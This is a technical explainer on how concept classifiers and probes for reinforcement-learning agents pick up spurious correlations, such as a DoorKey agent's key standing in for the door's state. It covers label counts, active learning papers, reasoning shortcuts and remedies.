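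When an example breaks the correlation, the two contributions have opposite signs. If the training set has equal numbers of open and closed doors and the agent has the key, a closed door gets 92 per cent of the score an open door would. The probe therefore classifies the closed door as open, with almost its usual confidence.

Reward training could easily produce such a latent. Having the key changes where the DoorKey agent should go next, whereas the door's state matters mainly once the agent reaches it. Neural networks trained on raw images also tend to learn simple features over complex ones, though no single penalty explains this tendency.

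### How often a small sample contains no exception

An untrained agent produces exceptions by accident, because it may wander around with the key for a long time. A competent agent walks straight from the key to the door. If its episodes last 20 steps and only one state in each shows the key in hand and the door closed, exceptions make up 5 per cent of its states. The chance that n independently drawn labelled states contain no exception is

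$$P(\text{no exception})=(1-r)^n$$

where r is the share of exceptions among the states.

| Share of exceptions | 20 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels | 300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If a spurious correlation fails in a fraction r of states, about 3/r labels are needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one exception, or 59 labels when r is 5 per cent. Labels from early in training help because the untrained agent encounters more exceptions. This is a reason to keep old labels in LICORICE even when the labelled states no longer resemble what the agent sees.

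Some spurious correlations hold in every state a good policy visits. In DoorKey, using the key unlocks and opens the door in one action. The door can be unlocked but closed only if the agent shuts it again, which an efficient agent never does. Labelling randomly sampled states from that agent therefore can't distinguish "open" from "unlocked", no matter how many are labelled.

A single exception may also be too few to change the classifier. With the two-number latent above and 100 labelled states, 50 of which have an open door and the key in hand, logistic regression with λ = 0.001 needs at least seven exceptions among the 50 closed-door states before it stops outputting "open" whenever the agent has the key. When 5 per cent of states are exceptions, 100 random labels include seven or more only 23 per cent of the time. A weaker penalty lowers the number required, but a classifier with 512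 inputs can then memorise the exceptions through details unrelated to the door.

### When active queries find the exceptions

Suppose a pool of 1,000 states contains 50 exceptions, and a committee has five members. If three members rely on the key and two on the door, the variation ratio is 0.4 at every exception and 0 elsewhere. The next 20 queries then all go to exceptions, whereas 20 random queries would include one on average. But if all five members rely on the key, they also agree at the exceptions, so the variation ratio is 0 there too and does not direct queries to them.

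If each member independently had a 90 per cent chance of relying on the key, all five would do so 59 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because the members share an architecture and a training set and so tend to find the same things easy to learn. Adding members therefore helps less than it would if they were independent.

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested active queries on image and text classifiers, not agents. They used one network instead of a committee and requested labels for the examples where its highest class probability was lowest. In the Waterbirds dataset, the network must tell land birds from water birds in photographs edited to put each bird against a land or water background. The background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training pictures but in only half of the test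 pictures. The network started with 40 labelled pictures and acquired labels for 320 more, five at a time.

Average accuracy was 11 percentage points higher with active queries than with random ones, mostly because of a 25-point gain on pictures with the wrong background. Active queries needed only a fifth of the labels to match the final accuracy of random queries. In a smaller experiment, with label counts closer to those used in this field (32 starting labels and 64 queries), accuracy averaged about 86 per cent with active queries and 70 per cent with random ones. The advantage shrank as exceptions became more common, because random queries then included them too.

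Active choice helped only networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Networks that started from random weights gained nothing from it, and some did worse. On Waterbirds, such a network selected too many pictures with water in the background, whichever bird they showed. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes both bird and background easy to read from the latents. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result. A linear classifier correctly identified the combination of bird and background 40 per cent of the time from pretrained latents and 31 per cent from untrained ones, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

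Pretraining wasn't sufficient either. On tissue samples and satellite images, which differ greatly from ordinary photographs, actively choosing which examples to label did no better than choosing at random. This is a bad sign for agents, whose networks often start from random weights and whose frames may look nothing like photographs. LICORICE's advantage over random queries doesn't show whether spurious correlations persist, because its concept error was measured on episodes in which the same correlations may hold as in training.

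### Later findings on uncertainty and exceptions

Later papers disagree about whether choosing examples by uncertainty finds exceptions. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, argue that it often misses them, because a classifier that relies on a correlate is confidently wrong at exceptions, like the probe above. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2024), in *ALVIN*, make the same observation. Their method creates artificial points in the latent space between common and rare examples of the same class, then requests labels for the real examples closest to them.

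Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues instead use records of where each example came from. In one experiment, a network classifies coloured handwritten digits from four sources. Colour goes with one class in three of the sources and with the other class in the fourth, which supplies 10 per cent of the 4,000 images. The method averages the network's uncertainty over each source,

$$\text{AvgScore}(s)=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i\in s}\text{Score}(x_i)$$

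and takes its next queries from the source with the highest average. The table gives the number of labels each method needed to reach a given accuracy in the worst group, where a group is a combination of class and colour.

| Queries chosen by | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain source | 67 | 106 | 427 |
| Equal numbers from each source | 257 | 360 | not reached |
| Most uncertain images | 350 | 736 | not reached |
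| Random choice | not reached | not reached | not reached |

Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues say that choosing images by their individual uncertainty fails, but it reached 70 per cent, while random choice never reached 60. Their results are therefore closer to those of Tamkin and colleagues than their argument implies. Using information about each image's source still reduced the number of labels required by a factor of five to seven. Even taking equal numbers of images from each source, which requires no measure of uncertainty, worked better than choosing the most uncertain images.

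For an agent, a source could be a training checkpoint, a starting layout or a kind of reset. However, Score is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which measures how unclear a state is. Expected information gain subtracts this quantity for that reason, but Score might rank a source full of blurred camera frames first. The method also depends on the sources being different, and its advantage shrank when each source contained up to 10 per cent of the other kind of image.

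*Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Chew and Wang, 2026) supports Tamkin and colleagues' result on finding exceptions. Three active learning methods chose batches in which 30 to 54 per cent of the examples were exceptions, compared with 3.6 per cent for random selection. But Chew and Wang found that ordinary training did not use these examples effectively. They started with 4,500 labels and acquired 500 more. The table shows accuracy on exceptions, in per cent, for pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph.

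| Queries chosen by | Ordinary training | Their method, CAML |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.4 | 29.1 |
| Low confidence | 40.6 | 53.3 |
| Coverage of the pool (CoreSet) | 41.0 | 68.8 |
| Uncertainty and variety (BADGE) | 40.5 | 54.9 |

CoreSet found the most exceptions, but with ordinary training it was hardly more accurate than the other active methods. Chew and Wang give two reasons. A batch of 100 new labels makes up only 2 per cent of a set of 4,600, so it has little influence on the loss, and a large network can memorise the exceptions without changing its general rule. The first reason matters much less with few labels. If an annotator adds ten states to a set of 40, the new states make up a fifth of the total, though the network could still memorise the exceptions, whatever the size of the set.

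CAML gives the new labels a separate role. If L_old and L_new are the losses on the old and new labels, and η is the size of a training step, its basic objective is

$$L=L_{\text{old}}(\theta)+L_{\text{new}}\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big)$$

The second term measures how well the network does on the new labels after a training step on the old ones. For small η, the objective is approximately L_old + L_new − η∇L_old·∇L_new, so it favours parameters for which the same change reduces both losses. Relying more on the key would improve the fit to the old DoorKey labels but worsen the fit to the exceptions, so the last term discourages it. Chew and Wang compared CAML only with ordinary training, and simply giving the new labels more weight might achieve part of the gain.

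### How pseudo-labels entrench a correlate

Pseudo-labels can undo the benefit of exceptions that an annotator has already labelled. Suppose a set of 100 labelled states includes five exceptions, in which the agent holds the key but the door is closed, and these are too few to stop the classifier relying on the key. An experimenter then uses this classifier to label 10,000 more states, including 500 exceptions, and it labels all 500 "open". The new training set contains five correct labels and 500 wrong ones for exceptions, so a classifier that fits it well will output "open" for them.

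A confidence threshold removes few of the wrong labels, because the classifier is nearly as confident about the exceptions as about real open doors. Balancing the two classes doesn't help either, because the wrong labels are counted in the "open" class. Each human label would need about a hundred times the weight of a pseudo-label for the two sets to have equal influence.

Copying labels to neighbouring time steps until the agent uses its toggle action avoids this problem, because that rule depends on the door and not on the key. When pseudo-labels must come from a classifier, looking for exceptions to the correlation before extending the labels is safer than doing so afterwards.

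### Correct answers from wrong concepts

A network can also learn wrong concepts when it has no concept labels. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a network predicts concepts and fixed logical rules turn them into an answer. The training data usually includes the correct answers but not the concept values. The network can therefore learn a reasoning shortcut, which is a wrong assignment of concepts that still gives the right answers.

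*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* illustrates this with a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still always stops correctly. The mistake becomes dangerous if a new rule lets the car pass red lights in an emergency when nobody is on the road, because the car may then drive towards a pedestrian.

More formally, let g be the true concepts, β the rules, and α the function from true concepts to the ones the network predicts. The network gives the right answers if

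$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

Any α other than the identity that satisfies this condition is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, give an example with images of the digits 0 to 4. The network learns from four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two determine how it reads 0 and 1, but three ways of reading 2, 3 and 4 fit the last two.

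| Image shows | Correct reading | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

More images of the same sums wouldn't help. But a label for a 2, a 3 or a 4 rules out both shortcuts, while a label for a 0 or a 1 rules out neither. How much a concept label helps therefore depends heavily on which image it describes.

#### Training a committee to disagree

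BEARS finds the useful labels by training a committee whose members answer correctly but use different concepts. It trains the members one at a time. Member t maximises

$$\log p_t(y\mid x)+\gamma_1\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(C\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac1t\sum_{j=1}^{t}p_j(C\mid x)\Big)+\gamma_2\,H\big(p_t(C\mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards the right answer y. The second rewards concept predictions that differ from the committee's average, and the third rewards uncertainty about the concepts C. In the example above, three members, each with one of the three readings, would be certain about 0 and 1 but split evenly on 2, 3 and 4, which are the digits worth asking about.

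On this task, single networks answered at least 90 per cent of sums correctly but got only about 43 per cent of the concepts right. For the main architecture, their calibration error for concepts was 0.69. An ordinary committee reduced this only to 0.64, while BEARS reduced it to 0.37. The ordinary committee's small improvement suggests that different random starting weights may do little to stop networks from learning the same shortcut. LICORICE's committee trains on concept labels, so the comparison isn't direct, but the risk is similar.

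Marconato and colleagues then tested active queries on pictures of coloured shapes. The network had to judge whether three pictures followed the same pattern. It began with labels for ten red squares, and each later query gave the shape and colour of one object. With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90 per cent after 50 queries, which supplied 100 concept values. Accuracy levelled off at about 75 per cent both when objects were queried at random and when the queries targeted those about which a single ordinary network was least certain.

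These pictures are artificial, and the researchers had already cut them into single objects. The query experiment also doesn't include an ordinary committee. On real driving scenes, BEARS reduced the overall calibration error from 0.84 to 0.58, which still leaves the network badly overconfident. The method also requires tuning γ₁ and γ₂. If they are too small, the members tend to converge on the same shortcut, and if they are too large, the members may answer badly.

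An agent with a concept bottleneck can develop reasoning shortcuts if reward helps to train its concept predictor g. The policy f is also learned, which gives the agent even more freedom than fixed rules would. For example, g could always swap "left" and "right", and f could learn to swap them back. LICORICE prevents this by training g only on labels, so wrong concepts come mainly from spurious correlations in the labelled states. An experimenter could use the idea behind BEARS to address these, by requiring committee members to fit the labelled states and rewarding them for disagreeing on unlabelled ones, but this combination appears untested on agents.

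### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a spurious correlate in an actual agent. Their agents, called SCoBots, extract the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position. They then compute relations between objects, such as distances, and use these relations to choose an action. The researchers also turned the policy into rules a person can read.

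In Pong, the rules showed that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle where a person would expect it to follow the ball. The computer-controlled opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good substitute for the ball's. The problem did not show up in the reward, because the substitute works in the ordinary game. Agents with ordinary networks had the same weakness, and hiding the opponent made them play much worse. Delfosse and colleagues corrected their agent by removing the concepts that involved the opponent's paddle.

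The SCoBots' concepts came from an object extractor, not from a classifier trained on sparse labels. The positions of the ball and the paddle could both be correct, and the policy's mistake was in which one it used. An agent can therefore rely on a spurious correlate even with good concepts, but the case does not show how many labels would prevent a classifier from learning one. Readable concepts were still useful, because the researchers could see from the rules that the policy relied on the wrong paddle.

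### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies find or create examples in which the spurious correlation does not hold. These remedies differ in how many labels they need and in what else the experimenter must be able to do.

| Remedy | New labels | Other requirements | Trials on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label states from other policies | About 3/r for one exception | Time to run these policies | LICORICE uses successive policies, but without a test for correlates |
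| Reset to rare combinations | Few, or none if a program sets the concept | A simulator, or a person to rearrange the scene | Constructed scenes for a robot arm (Bobu and colleagues) |
| Edit recorded states | None if the edit sets the concept | A way to change one thing in a picture | Apparently none for concept classifiers |
| Ask people which features matter | A few answers per concept | Inputs that match separate features | Robot arm with simulated answers; a similar correction in Pong |
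| Give labelled exceptions more weight | None | Exceptions in the labelled set | Image and text classifiers only |
| Test on decorrelated states | About ten per combination | Resets or edits | Pong with the opponent hidden |

Using other policies is the simplest option when no simulator can set up arbitrary states. Adding some random actions to a trained DoorKey policy would keep the agent in front of the closed door for longer. If this raised the share of exceptions from 5 to 20 per cent, the number of labels needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one exception would fall from 59 to 14. Random actions also sometimes shut the door again, which gives examples of a door that is unlocked but not open.

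Resets are more precise. In a simulator, a program can place the key and set the door independently, then record the correct label without an annotator. Outside a simulator, someone may have to open and close a real door, and needing fewer labels may not justify the effort.

Edited states give the sharpest contrast because an experimenter can take a recorded frame and change only the square that shows the door, producing two otherwise identical pictures with different labels. The edited frame then has to go through the agent's network to produce the latents the probe needs. If the network has a memory, its latent also depends on earlier frames, and editing the last one could create a history that never occurs in play. Resetting the environment and acting from there avoids this.

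Anyone can easily say that having the key is irrelevant to whether the door is open, but that answer can be hard to apply. The robot arm's classifiers and the SCoBots received named quantities, so the researchers could remove the irrelevant ones. With a latent of 512 numbers, the experimenter first has to find the direction that encodes having the key, which requires labels for "has key". Removing that direction may also remove information about the door if the network encodes the two in overlapping ways.

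If the labelled set already contains exceptions to the spurious correlation, reweighting makes better use of them. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) reweights without anyone having to identify the exceptions. The method sorts the labelled examples of each class by the trained network's loss, takes the k highest and the k lowest, and retrains only the last layer on this balanced set. Exceptions tend to have high losses, so they make up a larger share of the new set. With few labels, the losses should come from states held out of training, because a classifier that has memorised its training labels has a low loss on all of them. Mislabelled states also have high losses, so an annotator should check the selected states.

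A decorrelated test shows whether the classifier needs repair, though it doesn't repair it. In DoorKey, the experimenter would collect ten states for each combination of key and door, including states where the door is open and the agent has dropped the key. A classifier that relies entirely on the key might be right in 95 per cent of on-policy states but would get only half of these 40 right. It would fail on all ten states with the key in hand and the door closed, so the 95 per cent interval for its accuracy on such states would run from 0 to 28 per cent. Ten labels are therefore enough to detect complete dependence on the correlate. Detecting partial dependence takes more labels, because a classifier that gets seven of the ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 40 to 89 per cent.
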